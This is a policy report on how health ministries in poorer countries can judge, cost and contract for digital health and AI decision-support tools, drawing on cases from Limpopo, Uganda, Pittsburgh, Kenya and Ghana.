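*Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (Heeks, 2003) turns the theory into a step-by-step method that a ministry can use before it signs anything. For each of the seven dimensions, the scorer writes down what the design assumes and what is true now, then rates the gap from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 70. A project scoring up to 14 may well succeed, and one scoring 15 to 28 might be a partial failure. From 29 to 42 it might fail totally or in part, and from 43 to 56 it may well fail. Above 56 it will almost certainly fail unless someone narrows the gaps.

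The table applies the method to Limpopo. The facts come from the two evaluations, and the scores are judgements.

| Dimension | What the design assumed | What was there | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Coded records of every visit, shared by 42 hospitals | Paper cards, and late or missing entries | 7 |
| Technology | Cooled server rooms, steady power, working networks | Surges, power cuts, delayed cabling | 8 |
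| Processes | One standard way to admit, discharge and bill | Paper and computer side by side, discharges left out | 7 |
| Objectives and values | Staff want better management information | Staff want enough trained colleagues and equipment | 7 |
| Staffing and skills | Nurses and clerks can use computers | Many could not, and training came late | 8 |
| Management and structures | One team sees the project through | Senior people left, repairs took weeks | 6 |
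| Other resources | 18 months and one contract are enough | Unfinished after IBM's contract, then a second one | 7 |

The total is 50, in the band for projects that may well fail. A scorer who gave every row one point less would get 43 and stay in that band, but one who gave every row one point more would get 57, in the band for near-certain failure.

Hindsight inflates some of these scores. Nobody in 1997 could have known that the senior managers would leave. But a visitor could have checked the wiring, asked how many nurses had used a computer and found out what they thought the hospital needed most. The rows for technology, staffing and objectives total 23 out of 30, which would have been enough to justify a smaller start. The province could have begun with patient registration, which clerks found useful, and added the laboratory and finances once that worked. Heeks and colleagues similarly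 suggest freezing one or more of the dimensions so that a project changes fewer things at once.

Adding up the scores can also hide a single gap large enough to cause failure. If the Gambian hospital's oxygen concentrators score 10 for technology and 2 for everything else, the total is 22, which corresponds to a partial failure at worst, yet they failed completely. A host should therefore look at its highest score as well as its total, and treat a 9 or 10 on any row as a reason to wait until someone has fixed the problem.

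More recent evidence from users fits the theory. *Integration of a Digital Health Intervention Into Immunization Clinic Workflows in Kenya* (2023) examines an electronic vaccination register. Staff generally accepted it, although software bugs made key fields display incorrectly and many clinics had trouble getting access or syncing records. Staff were more satisfied where the register matched the way they already worked, and they wanted to stop filling in paper forms alongside it. The study measured whether people found the register usable, which is much easier to achieve than improving vaccination.

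### Uganda's halt on pilots

A pilot narrows the gap artificially because the donor pays for the phones, the developers answer every call, and the project usually picks a clinic with a keen manager. None of this carries over to the next hundred clinics, so the ministry can learn little about them from a successful pilot. Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues report in *Scaling Up mHealth* (2013) that about 23 of 36 mobile phone health projects in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage.

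Even the successful projects added to the burden. Each usually had its own phones, forms and server, so a health worker might report the same malaria cases to two projects and again on the ministry's paper form. In January 2012 the ministry's director general of health services, Jane Aceng, ordered digital health projects to halt until the ministry had approved them. Projects had to fit in with the national systems and show who would own and run them later.

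That year Uganda was extending DHIS2, a free system for collecting health statistics, to all its districts. The completeness of outpatient reports rose from a little over a third to 85% in a year, according to *Strengthening district-based health reporting through the district health management information software system* (Kiberu, Matovu and colleagues, 2014). The ministry and UNICEF also expanded mTrac, which lets health workers report disease cases and medicine stocks by text message, to the whole country. A national eHealth policy followed in 2016.

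It is hard to say how much of this the order achieved, since work on both DHIS2 and mTrac had begun before it. *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of Uganda and China, argues that many digital projects attract plenty of users among health workers and patients but never gain the acceptance needed to become part of the national health system. On this view, innovations result from bargaining between parties that each want their own version adopted. If that is right, the order probably mattered mainly by changing that bargaining, because a donor now needed the ministry's approval before starting a project.

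### Computerised ordering and child deaths

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, in the United States, moved its doctors from handwritten orders for drugs and tests to a commercial computer system. The whole hospital switched over in six days. The project succeeded by the usual standards, because the system ran and the staff used it.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) examined 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred to Pittsburgh. In the 13 months before the system was introduced, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. The odds of death were still more than three times as high after adjustment for other differences between the two groups, such as how ill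 the children were.

To explain the deaths, the researchers pointed to how the system had changed the first minutes after a very sick child arrived, rather than to wrong doses or faulty advice. Staff used to order drugs while the child was on the way, but now they could not enter orders until the child had arrived and been registered. An order that had taken seconds with a pen took a minute or two on screen, which kept a doctor or nurse away from the bed, and the screens sometimes froze when the network was busy. At the same time, the hospital had moved its critical drugs from the intensive care unit to the central pharmacy.

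Other children's hospitals soon checked their own records. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, studied a Seattle hospital that had installed the same vendor's software. Deaths in its intensive care unit went from 4.2% to 3.5%, which could easily be chance. In 2007, Keene, Ashton and colleagues found no increase in deaths at a New York hospital. In 2010, Longhurst, Parast and colleagues reported that deaths at Stanford's children's hospital fell by about a fifth after it introduced computerised ordering.

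Most people who have compared these hospitals attribute the difference to how each hospital introduced the software. Seattle, for instance, had prepared standard sets of intensive care orders that doctors could call up together, while Pittsburgh's doctors had to enter many of theirs one by one. This explanation is plausible, and the delays at Pittsburgh are specific enough to believe, but it is not proven. All of these were before-and-after comparisons, and Pittsburgh's five months fell mostly in winter, when a children's hospital sees different illnesses. The other hospitals could also learn from Pittsburgh's mistakes, and a hospital whose deaths had risen would have had little reason to publish that.

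A buyer who asked only whether the product worked would have received the same answer in Pittsburgh and Seattle. Pittsburgh had researchers who found the problem there by comparing nearly 2,000 records. The hypothetical district, with one data officer, would have been unable to detect its 21 extra deaths.

### Two systems that lasted

DHIS2 collects monthly totals from clinics, such as births and vaccinations, for district and national managers. It grew out of a small database that South African researchers and the University of Oslo built in the mid-1990s for a few districts around Cape Town. The early version spread through South Africa while Limpopo's hospital system was failing. The university later rebuilt it for the web, and dozens of poorer countries now use it for their national health statistics. OpenMRS holds individual patients' records. The Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, which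 was supporting HIV clinics in western Kenya, started it in 2004 with the charity Partners In Health. Thousands of clinics now use it.

People who admire these systems usually credit gradual growth, local developers and open code, which anyone may copy and change without paying. Gradual growth has the best support, since DHIS and the Limpopo system faced the same shortages in the same country at the same time. DHIS started by collecting a short list of numbers from each clinic once a month. That was a much easier job than running a hospital system, which has to work at every desk all day, so the comparison doesn't show whether the slow pace or the modest aim made the difference. In *Networks of Action*, Braa, Monteiro and Sahay (2004) argue that isolated sites tend to fail and that linked sites survive by sharing training and solutions. Braa was one of the founders of DHIS, so this is partly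 an account of his own success.

Local developers explain less of DHIS2's adoption than the term suggests, because national teams adapt the software and train its users while the core code still comes from Oslo. The Oslo group also took the early software to Cuba, where the health ministry did not adopt it. Ethiopia rejected it in the 2000s and adopted it about ten years later. Local skill was evidently not enough without a ministry that wanted the software.

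Open code protects a ministry from having to replace its system after a dispute with the vendor, as Ghana did with its national records system, but it doesn't provide staff. In August 2024, 32 people from the ministry, donors and other organisations rated Kenya's HIV records system, which is built on OpenMRS, for *Maturity assessment of KenyaEMR*. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 4.4 for technical standards and the ability to exchange data, 2.9 for computing infrastructure and 2.3 for management and workforce. Most of the raters were involved in the system, so they had no obvious reason to mark it down.

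Another possible explanation for the success of DHIS2 and OpenMRS is long-term funding. Norway's aid agency has supported DHIS2 for most of its life, and American HIV funding paid for many OpenMRS sites, some of which were in trouble once that funding was cut in 2025. Open, locally run systems without a long-term funder have mostly disappeared, and people overlook them when explaining why such systems succeed.

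### Why decision support goes unused

Clinical decision support is hard to get right because it has to change what a health worker does while the patient is in the room. Jain, Bodade and Pati (2025), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) on Clinical Outcomes*, attribute its low use in poorer countries to a lack of awareness, training and infrastructure. They add that most of these systems are designed for rich countries, where the available tests and treatment guidelines may be different. A nurse will soon stop looking at a screen that recommends tests the clinic doesn't have. Clinicians also learn to dismiss alerts when there are too many. Jain and colleagues do cite a success, e-ALMANACH, an electronic guide to treating children with fever, which improved children's outcomes and led to more sensible use of antibiotics.

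These reasons come from the background to a systematic review planned by Jain and colleagues, which has not yet produced results. The review will also leave largely open why health workers don't use decision support software. It will include only studies that compare outcomes with and without the software, and will exclude those based on interviews alone. That is a sound way to find out whether the software helps patients, but interviews are how researchers learn why health workers stopped using it.

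## Deciding whether to accept a tool

A host can find out most of what it needs to know before it signs anything, and it should start with the questions that are easiest to answer so that it can reject a bad offer early. The host names the health problem, compares the tool with simpler remedies, checks the site and adds up the cost, then accepts the tool, accepts it with conditions or refuses it. The most relevant guidance is WHO's *Medical device donations* (2024), the second edition of a guide for donors and recipients of equipment. Its definition of a medical device includes software.

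### The problem and the simpler remedies

WHO wants donors to give only what a recipient has asked for, and recipients to keep a ranked list of needs to compare each offer with. Offers of AI tools often start with the product instead. On a health information forum, NPW remarked in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare* that Horizon1000 seemed to offer "a panoply of solutions" and that it would be better to start with what health workers need to know.

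A useful problem statement includes a number and leaves out the tool. People can check a statement like "one in five children with fever goes home without a malaria test," unlike "our nurses need decision support." It also suggests causes to investigate, since the clinic may have run out of test kits, or the nurse may be rushed or not know the guideline. An LLM would help mainly when the nurse doesn't know the guideline.

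In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians tested only about 5% of the patients they had classed as at risk of diabetes, with or without the tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). If the price of the test was the reason, free testing would help more than better advice.

WHO makes a similar point about hardware. Weighing scales, simple diagnostic tests and pulse oximeters do far more for public health than advanced intensive care equipment, and a cash gift sometimes does more than donated goods. A ministry can ask the donor what the same money would buy in test kits, extra nurses or a telephone line to a doctor.

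Simpler remedies can fail too. Penda Health, which runs the clinics in the Kenyan trial, first tried decision support with fixed rules. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the rules could not handle the variety of patients its clinicians saw. A host should write down what each remedy has achieved elsewhere, including those it prefers.

### WHO's duties, applied to AI

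Most of the duties WHO sets out for donors and recipients also apply to AI, but several need to be broadened. The right-hand columns of the table are an adaptation, not part of WHO's text.

| WHO's duty for a device | The same duty for an AI tool | Does WHO's wording suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Give only what the recipient has asked for | The same | Yes |
| Confirm that the recipient has trained users, technicians and running costs | Also confirm that someone with clinical training can judge the output | Needs widening |
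| Test that the device works before shipping and on arrival | Measure accuracy on local patients | Needs widening |
| Secure the maker's support for at least three years | Keep the service available for that long, at a known price | Needs widening |
| Agree how to handle software updates | Give notice of each change and time to test it | Needs widening |
| Supply manuals and labels in a language commonly used locally | Show that the tool itself works in the languages of staff and patients | Needs adding |
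| Plan for disposal | Return or delete patient data when the tool goes | Needs adding |
| None | Settle who may store patient records and train models on them | Needs adding |

WHO defines a donation as something for which the donor gets no value back, material or immaterial. A vendor that offers a "free" tool but keeps patients' records to improve its product does get value back. By that definition the clinic is exchanging data for the tool, and the host should examine the exchange as strictly as any other purchase.

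WHO's clause on software updates deals with maintenance, such as a new version for a changed operating system. An AI update can also change the medical advice, so the host needs a say over when it takes effect. WHO also asks for manuals in a language people can read, but a chatbot with a perfect Kinyarwanda manual may still answer badly in Kinyarwanda. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* tested how well LLMs could grade answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers, and they did substantially worse when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English. Those models were from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the vendor should have to show that they do.

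Where no public authority has the power to enforce rules on medical devices, WHO places the entire responsibility for a donation on the recipient. This is a heavy burden for a district health office, and a good reason to have a written policy before the first offer arrives.

### The site check

WHO's acceptance checklist covers power supply, space, staff and running costs but sets no pass marks, so a keen manager can answer yes to almost anything. The pass marks below are judgements. A ministry may well choose others, but it should set its marks before it visits the clinics.

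| What to check | Question | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Does the device stay on all day? | It runs for 95% of opening hours over four weeks, counting time on battery |
| Network | Does the reply arrive while the patient is still in the room? | 19 of 20 test requests get a reply within 30 seconds, at the busiest hour, on ten different days |
| Staff time for checking | Who reads the tool's output afterwards, and when? | The rota has hours for one case per clinic per day, and lists the duties those people will drop |
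| Person in charge | Who can switch the tool off? | A named person and a deputy have written authority to stop it the same day without asking the donor |
| Referral | Where do the patients go if the tool flags them? | The receiving hospital saw at least 8 of the last 10 patients referred for the condition in good time |

A clinic should pass all five, because a fast connection can't make up for having nowhere to send patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If no specialist had been within reach, the same alert would have frightened the parents without helping the child.

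Staff time is the hardest requirement to meet. In the example district of 40 clinics, reviewing one case per clinic per day means 10,000 cases a year. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours, the work of nearly two full-time doctors. The reviewers can work outside the clinic. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a panel of medical experts that reviews transcripts of health workers' calls within the hour. Few districts could keep up that pace after a trial, but a doctor in the capital could read a daily sample from 40 rural clinics.

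Requiring all the marks removes more clinics than people expect. Suppose 34 of the 40 clinics pass on power, 34 on network and 34 on referral. If the failures are unrelated, only about 25 pass all three. In practice the same remote clinics tend to fail several marks, so somewhat more than 25 would probably pass.

### What the tool costs

The total cost of ownership is everything the host and donor spend on a tool over its life, including training, checking, repair, connection and removal. In the Kenyan trial, the AI model cost $0.04 per patient, so using it for 500,000 visits a year would cost the district $20,000. This low cost can make the other expenses seem minor.

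The best published prices for those items come from Vital Wave and Digital Square's *Understanding Total Cost of Ownership for Digital Health* (2021), which examined stock-management software in five countries. A typical national system for 6,000 health facilities cost $4.8 million over five years, of which 47% went to running the system and 21% to the first round of training. One country paid $300 for each mobile device. Classroom training in one country cost $450 per user per year, while a programme that trained experienced users to teach their colleagues cost about $8.

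Two studies give a price for clinicians' time. The Borgen Project, a charity, reports from a Rwandan study that it cost $5.43 for a general practitioner to answer a health worker's question. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* gives $3.35 for a clinician's response to a written case in Kenya. Both prices are for writing an answer rather than checking one, but either job requires a clinician to read the case and form a view. The calculation uses the higher price because the reviewer should know more than the person being reviewed.

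The table's sample size for repeat testing comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in which a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the Penda clinics. The table is also based on clinics that have three users each and already have computers and electronic records.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
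| Model use | 500,000 visits at $0.04 | $20,000 |
| Case review | 10,000 cases at $5.43 | $54,300 |
| Repeat testing | Two rounds of 1,469 cases at $5.43 | $16,000 |
| Network and devices | $30 a month per clinic (assumed); 120 devices at $300, with a fifth replaced each year | $21,600 |
| Training | 120 users at $150 (assumed, between the two published prices) | $18,000 |
| Support | One technician (assumed) | $12,000 |
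| Total | | $141,900 |

The full cost is about 28 cents a visit, seven times the price of the model. Case review is the largest item at 38%. Case review and repeat testing, which both take clinicians' time, make up half the total. If a donor gives software credits, they cover the $20,000 for the model, and the district has to find the remaining $122,000 every year.

Some of these figures could be far off. At the classroom price, training would cost $54,000, as much as case review. The table also leaves out project management and governance, two of the five costs that Vital Wave and Digital Square found budgets commonly omit or get wrong. If these made up 11% and 8% of the total, the top of the ranges the two organizations observed, the total would be about $175,000. I have found no complete costing of a medical AI tool to compare this with, and *Current challenges for global equity related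 to the implementation of artificial intelligence* says that none has appeared. It mentions a health system that budgeted $1.7 million over five years for four tools, or $85,000 a year for each.

 

A tool can lengthen visits, and the extra time doesn't appear in any budget. iAfrica reported that in Penda's own 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.43 minutes with the tool and 13.01 without. Over 500,000 visits, that difference would take 28,500 hours, the working year of about 15 clinicians. In the later randomised trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may shrink to almost nothing with practice or a better design. The host should time some visits before and after introducing the tool, because longer visits keep patients in the queue waiting.

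The tool may also save money. In the trial, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, nearly four times what the model cost. Agweyu and colleagues call this a positive signal but warn that the total cost of ownership might change that assessment. In the example district it does, because saving $0.15 on every visit would come to $75,000, about half the full cost. The district might save even less, since public clinics usually buy cheaper drugs than private ones, and any saving on medicines that patients pay for themselves goes to the patients.

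### The argument over waiting

Bill Gates told an audience in Rwanda in July 2026 that if AI followed the usual course, it would reach rich countries first and benefit a narrow part of the world. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) quotes him calling this "a great injustice" and arguing that Africa's health workers are the most overloaded anywhere and need the help most. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information technology, takes a similar view in Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, saying that technology is a natural choice for a country with few natural resources, not an afterthought.

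There is substantial evidence for this position. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and Mateen (2026) collected real questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers. All five LLMs they tested gave better answers than local clinicians on every measure, and stronger models have come out since. Where the nearest doctor is a day's travel away, the fair comparison for a tool is the care people get now.

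The trial allows a rough estimate of how delaying the tool would affect patients. Its adjusted result was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so it could not rule out that the tool has no benefit. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients in the example district, a year's delay would mean 2,500 treatment failures that it could have prevented, at a cost of about $57 per failure prevented. At the unfavourable end of the range, using the tool for that year would cause 500 more failures.

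Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, thinks AI could bridge the gap in primary care but warns against "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026). His example is the 2025 Penda study, whose reported falls of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors drew worldwide attention before anyone had results from a randomised trial. iAfrica reports that clinicians at first ignored over 35% of the most serious alerts, and that managers had to coach them and track ignored alerts. A clinic that adopts the software without such managers may not see these gains.

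Rare harm is another reason for caution. If one visit in 10,000 led to serious harm, as supposed earlier for the district, the trial's group of about 4,700 patients using the tool would have had less than one case on average. Even the district's sample of 10,000 reviewed visits would contain only about one. To have much chance of noticing such harm, reviewers would have to look at deaths and emergency admissions as well as random visits.

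Both sides can be right about different clinics. The case for early rollout is stronger than the case for waiting where someone can check the tool and patients can get the care it recommends, even though the evidence on outcomes is incomplete. Where neither is true, the estimate of 2,500 prevented failures doesn't apply, because it comes from urban private clinics with regular audits and peer review. The lack of a doctor on site shouldn't rule out a tool, since a doctor elsewhere can review cases. Rwanda's situation supports this reading. The World Economic Forum's *From pilots to scale* (2026) attributes the country's national health data centre to years of investment in basic systems, which most of its neighbours would have to make first.

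A ministry can settle the question for a given site with a modest study of how often present care goes wrong, how often the tool would have helped or misled, and whether staff would have noticed the difference. Reviewing old records isn't enough, because they leave out whatever the health worker missed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), physicians at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examined the same patients without knowing what the health worker had decided, and the researchers also compared the decisions with laboratory results. If a few weeks of such checks show that the clinic rarely misses anything serious, the tool can wait. If the clinic often misses serious problems and the tool would have caught most of them, delay is hard to defend.

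### Accept, accept with conditions or refuse

The host should accept a tool outright only if it addresses a problem on the host's list, the clinics pass the site check and somebody has committed to pay for every item in the budget. Few offers will meet all three requirements at first, so the usual answer will probably be to accept with conditions.

As a model for such conditions, WHO suggests that a donor who planned to give 20 dialysis machines might give 10, along with the water treatment and supplies to run them for several years. In the example district, the tool would cost about $72,000 a year in all 40 clinics without case review or repeat testing, or about $85,000 a year in 20 clinics with both. The smaller deployment would cost a little more and reach half as many patients, but the district could learn whether the tool was helping them and extend it to the other clinics later.

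Refusal is reasonable in cases like these:

- A donor offers software that finds tuberculosis on X-rays, but the district laboratory runs out of test cartridges for four months of the year. The district asks for cartridges instead.
- A vendor offers a chatbot for pregnant women that it has tested only in English, in a district where most women speak another language.
- The first year is free and the vendor won't name a price for the second.
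- The vendor wants to keep patients' records for training its models and won't offer the tool without them.
- Nurses already enter the same visit into two donors' systems, and the new tool would be a third.

In each case the host can say what would change its answer, which makes a refusal easier to give and more useful to the donor. WHO advises recipients to refuse quickly, preferably before anything ships, to explain why and to keep a record. It also notes that recipients with a written policy negotiate from a much stronger position. WHO traces many bad donations to the belief that "anything is better than nothing," an argument that a ministry short of doctors will hear often.

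## Writing the agreement with the donor and the vendor

The conditions a host sets for accepting a tool protect the host only if the donor and the vendor have signed them. Ghana and Kenya both came to depend on national health software that a private company owned, and both ended up in public disputes over it. Neither system is an AI tool, but an agreement for an AI tool has to settle the same matters.

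### Ghana's hospital records

In 2016 Ghana's health ministry hired Lightwave, a company founded by a Ghanaian, Sampson Djaba, to put electronic patient records into 23 facilities for $6 million. The company finished in December 2017. In March 2019 the ministry signed a second contract, for $100 million, to take the Lightwave Health Information Management System (LHIMS) to 950 facilities in three years. The ministry extended this contract twice. When it expired on 31 December 2024, LHIMS had reached about 450 facilities, including every teaching, regional and district hospital. Graphic Online's *Records of 14.2 million patients digitised* gives an idea of how many records the hospitals kept in it.

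A new government took office a week after the contract expired. Lightwave's project manager told MyJoyOnline that the company had asked for an extension, got no answer and kept the system running. In September 2025 Lightwave met the new health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh. The company says he told it to send an invoice for eight unpaid months and asked for a one-year licence and maintenance agreement, but the two sides never signed one.

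In October, hospitals lost access to the records. Akandoh said that the vendor had been switching the system off and on for more than two months, and that by 29 October it had been completely down for about two weeks. Staff went back to exercise books and paper folders. Elliot Koranteng, a kidney specialist in Kumasi, gave MyJoyOnline the example of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. A doctor who sees a level of 200 needs to know whether it has fallen from 300 or risen from 100, and without the records nobody could check. Hospitals also couldn't confirm who had insurance, and Mohammed (2025) reports that some insured patients had to pay or go home.

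The health minister complained that Lightwave had connected less than half the facilities for 77% of the money, MyJoyOnline reports. According to GhanaWeb's *LHIMS system disruption caused by vendor 'sabotage'* (2025), he also said that Lightwave had rejected clauses giving the state the data and administrator access, then shut the system down to get its way. The company denies all of this in a statement printed in Class FM's *Lightwave E-Healthcare refutes Health Minister's claims over National E-Health System*. It says that it sent back comments on the draft agreement and heard nothing more, and that LHIMS was still working in 211 facilities that had not cut off the company's support staff.

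The company has the stronger argument about money. It says the contract priced facilities by type, with $21 million for the four teaching hospitals and $17 million for all 646 health centres. On its figures, the 253 large hospitals come to $72 million. The other 197 facilities add at least $5 million, even if all of them were health centres, so the contract would have produced a total of about $77 million. The fault lay in the price schedule, which let the vendor earn three-quarters of the money while half the sites, nearly all of them small, had nothing.

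Akandoh's other complaint, that an audit found a hardware shortfall of at least $18 million, doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Lightwave denies that too. The ministry says the contract required 13,172 laptops, while Lightwave says 9,544. Anyone could check if the contract were public, but the minister told Citi Newsroom that it never went before Parliament.

They also disagree about where the records were. Akandoh said the server was in India. Lightwave said it was in a room at the ministry in Accra, and the previous health minister, Bernard Okoe Boye, agreed in Citi Newsroom's *NHIS System Saga* (2025). *Who owns Lightwave E-Health Solutions?* (Asante, 2025) confirmed from the company register that Lightwave's owner is Ghanaian but did not establish where the data were. If the company is right, the ministry was arguably in a worse position than the minister claimed. It owned the records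 and had them in its own building, but the licence for the software that managed them had ended with the contract.

### The replacement, and a second shutdown

The ministry's replacement is the Ghana Health Information Management System (GHIMS). MyJoyOnline reports that facilities had orders to use only GHIMS from November 2025. Okoe Boye objected that a competitor of Lightwave was behind it. That month, *Cape Coast Teaching Hospital not actively using GHIMS; Health Minister's claim false* (Agbove, 2025) disputed one of the first success stories. According to *CCTH rejects Fact-Check report, says GHIMS fully deployed in key units* (Acquah, 2025), the hospital replied that the fact-checkers had never contacted it.

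*Health Minister addresses vendor failure and data management reforms* (The New Statesman, 2026), which openly takes the government's side, reports that Akandoh told Parliament in November 2026 that the new system had been working for a year and that its data belonged fully to the state. An opposition spokesperson had told MyJoyOnline that the government had thrown away a working system and was paying twice for the same functions. *Vendor for Ghana Health Information Management System to Be Paid Within Days* (Dogbeda, 2026) reports that the GHIMS vendor was still waiting for money while the procurement authority regularised the arrangement. That report may confuse two systems, but if it is right, the new vendor spent its first year much as Lightwave had spent its last, waiting for payment under an arrangement that had not been regularised.

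The other system was DHIMS2, Ghana's version of the free DHIS2 software for health statistics. On 29 October 2026 the hosting company Akamai shut down its servers over an unpaid bill of $64,510.95. The HIV and tuberculosis trackers and the national malaria data also went offline, according to Ghanaian Times' *Minority in parliament demands answers over shutdown* (2026), and facilities again reported on paper. The bill was less than 0.005% of the health ministry's budget for the year. A ministry spokesman told Ansah (2026), in *DHIMS2 Restored After Ministry Resolves Hosting Payment Delay*, that the project was under investigation, so nobody could pay without special permission. The minister ordered the payment once he heard, and the system came back after about a week. Because DHIS2 is open-source, no vendor could withdraw the software, but the health service still depended on one company's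 servers and on its own ability to pay an invoice.

### Kenya's insurance system and data sent abroad

Kenya's dispute is over the digital system behind the Social Health Authority, the state health insurer. A private consortium supplies it under a ten-year contract worth 104.8 billion shillings, roughly $800 million. Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu found that the consortium would keep the system, its components and all the intellectual property, and that only the infrastructure would pass to the state (The Star, 2025). Citizen Digital's *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls* adds that the government had not sought competing bids. According to The Standard's *How govt broke the law when setting up SHA*, the contract also bars the government from accessing or controlling the system. Software companies often bar customers from a program's inner workings, so how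 unusual this clause is depends on its scope.

The government's replies have mostly been about money. Kenyans.co.ke's *David Ndii Dismisses Reports That Govt Spent Ksh104 Billion on SHA System* quotes the president's chief economic adviser as saying that the sum is user fees spread over ten years and that the state has spent nothing. In July 2026 the insurer and the Digital Health Agency said that no private company controls or pays out hospitals' money, Adhiambo (2026) reports in *SHA, DHA clarify Taifa Care claims and payment process*. President William Ruto said that investors own the equipment and the state never bought it, Tongola reports in *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract*. The auditor's main finding could stand even if all of this is true, and Ruto's version supports it. Renting software is normal, but a government that does so needs its own copy of the records and a way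 to leave the contract. On the auditor's account, Kenya could reach the end of the contract with servers and no right to the programs on them. Gathungu told MPs that whether to end the contract was up to them, Mwananchi reports.

In December 2025 Kenya signed a five-year health agreement with the United States, which offered up to $1.6 billion. The Consumers Federation of Kenya sued, arguing that the agreement exposed patients' data without proper safeguards, and within days the High Court in Nairobi suspended the data-sharing parts until it could hear the case. Officials had said that only aggregated data, without names, would leave the country.

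If a nurse's notes go to a model on a server in another country, the tool exports health data every time she uses it, and a court order against such transfers could stop the tool overnight. The agreement should therefore name the country where the model runs, list the data the tool sends there, and specify what the clinics will do if a court stops the transfer.

### What goes wrong without each clause

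Administrator access lets the host's staff add and remove users, read the logs and switch the tool off. Without it, a health officer who learns that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice has to ask the vendor to switch it off. Logs can also settle smaller disputes. For example, a count of logins would have shown how much Cape Coast Teaching Hospital was really using GHIMS.

A copy of the data is usable only if the host can open it without the vendor's software. Ghana's health service said after the 2026 shutdown that it had lost no data and had encrypted backups, but staff can't use backups to treat patients unless they can read them. For an AI tool, the copy should also include every reply and the model version that produced it. Otherwise nobody can work out later which patients received bad advice.

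The host also needs a pinned version, meaning a fixed release that stays in use until the host agrees to move, and notice before the vendor changes the model. Without both, nurses may end up using a model whose accuracy the host has not measured. In the example district, a repeat test covers 1,469 cases. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take one doctor about 490 hours, or 12 weeks, so 30 days' notice would be too short for the district to test the new model. Vendors retire old models, so a host can expect the old version to remain available alongside the new one for months, but not years.

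The right to test the tool and publish the results is easy to overlook because nobody expects to need it. Software licences sometimes forbid customers from publishing test results. Under such a licence, a district that found the tool failing on infants could not warn other districts. Kenyans know who owns their insurance system because the Auditor-General had a legal right to examine the contract. A host shouldn't count on having such an official for every tool.

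The agreement should set response times according to the danger, which a promise of "reasonable support" does not do. A tool that keeps recommending the wrong dose needs action the same day, while one that has stopped working is a nuisance if staff still know how to manage without it.

The agreement must also name who pays after the grant ends and how much. Otherwise, the clinics will learn this only when the first invoice arrives. The vendor must be paid on time as well. Lightwave says that the ministry was supposed to pay within 36 days but took about 300 on average, which left Lightwave short of money for the remaining sites. Vendors need a remedy for unpaid bills, but the agreement can require them to give several named officials written notice well in advance of any shutdown and to keep existing records accessible. It can also require hosting payments to continue during any investigation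 into the project.

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the host in agreed circumstances. Escrow is usually meant for the vendor's collapse, but Lightwave was still in business when the hospitals lost their records, so the agreement should also allow release after a long shutdown or when the contract expires. Escrow does less for AI than for older software. The company that wrote the nurse's application can deposit its own code, but the language model often belongs to another company, which is unlikely to deposit it.

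Ghana most obviously lacked an orderly handover. The contract ended in the last days of an outgoing government, and the company and the ministry improvised for nine months. Koranteng asked how hospitals would link patients' old LHIMS cards to the new system, a question somebody should have answered before the switch. The agreement should require the vendor to keep the service running for a fixed period after expiry, at the old price, while staff move and check the records. Choosing an expiry date well away from an election also helps.

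### Terms for a host with little bargaining power

The terms below are suggestions for the example district, each listed with its most likely source of leverage. The agreement also needs a clause on responsibility for harm to patients, but what that clause can include depends on national law.

| Clause | Term to ask for | How a weak host might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | Two named officials can manage users, read logs and switch the tool off | The donor makes it a condition of paying the vendor |
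| Usable copy of the data | Weekly export in a published format, which staff open and check every quarter | A national rule for all vendors |
| Notice of model changes | 90 days, except for urgent safety fixes | Several hosts ask together |
| Pinned version | The old version stays available for six months after the new one arrives | A downloadable model that the host can keep |
| Testing and publishing | The host may test at any time and publish after showing the vendor the results for 30 days | The donor wants the results too |
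| Response times | Dangerous advice: a reply in four hours, and a fix or switch-off within a day. Outage: two working days | The donor holds back part of each payment |
| Paying after the grant | A named payer and a maximum price for three years | The donor won't launch without it |
| Escrow | Release if the vendor closes or the service is down for 14 days | The donor pays the fee; open-source code doesn't need it |
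| Handover | Six months of service after expiry at the old price | A lender's standard contract |

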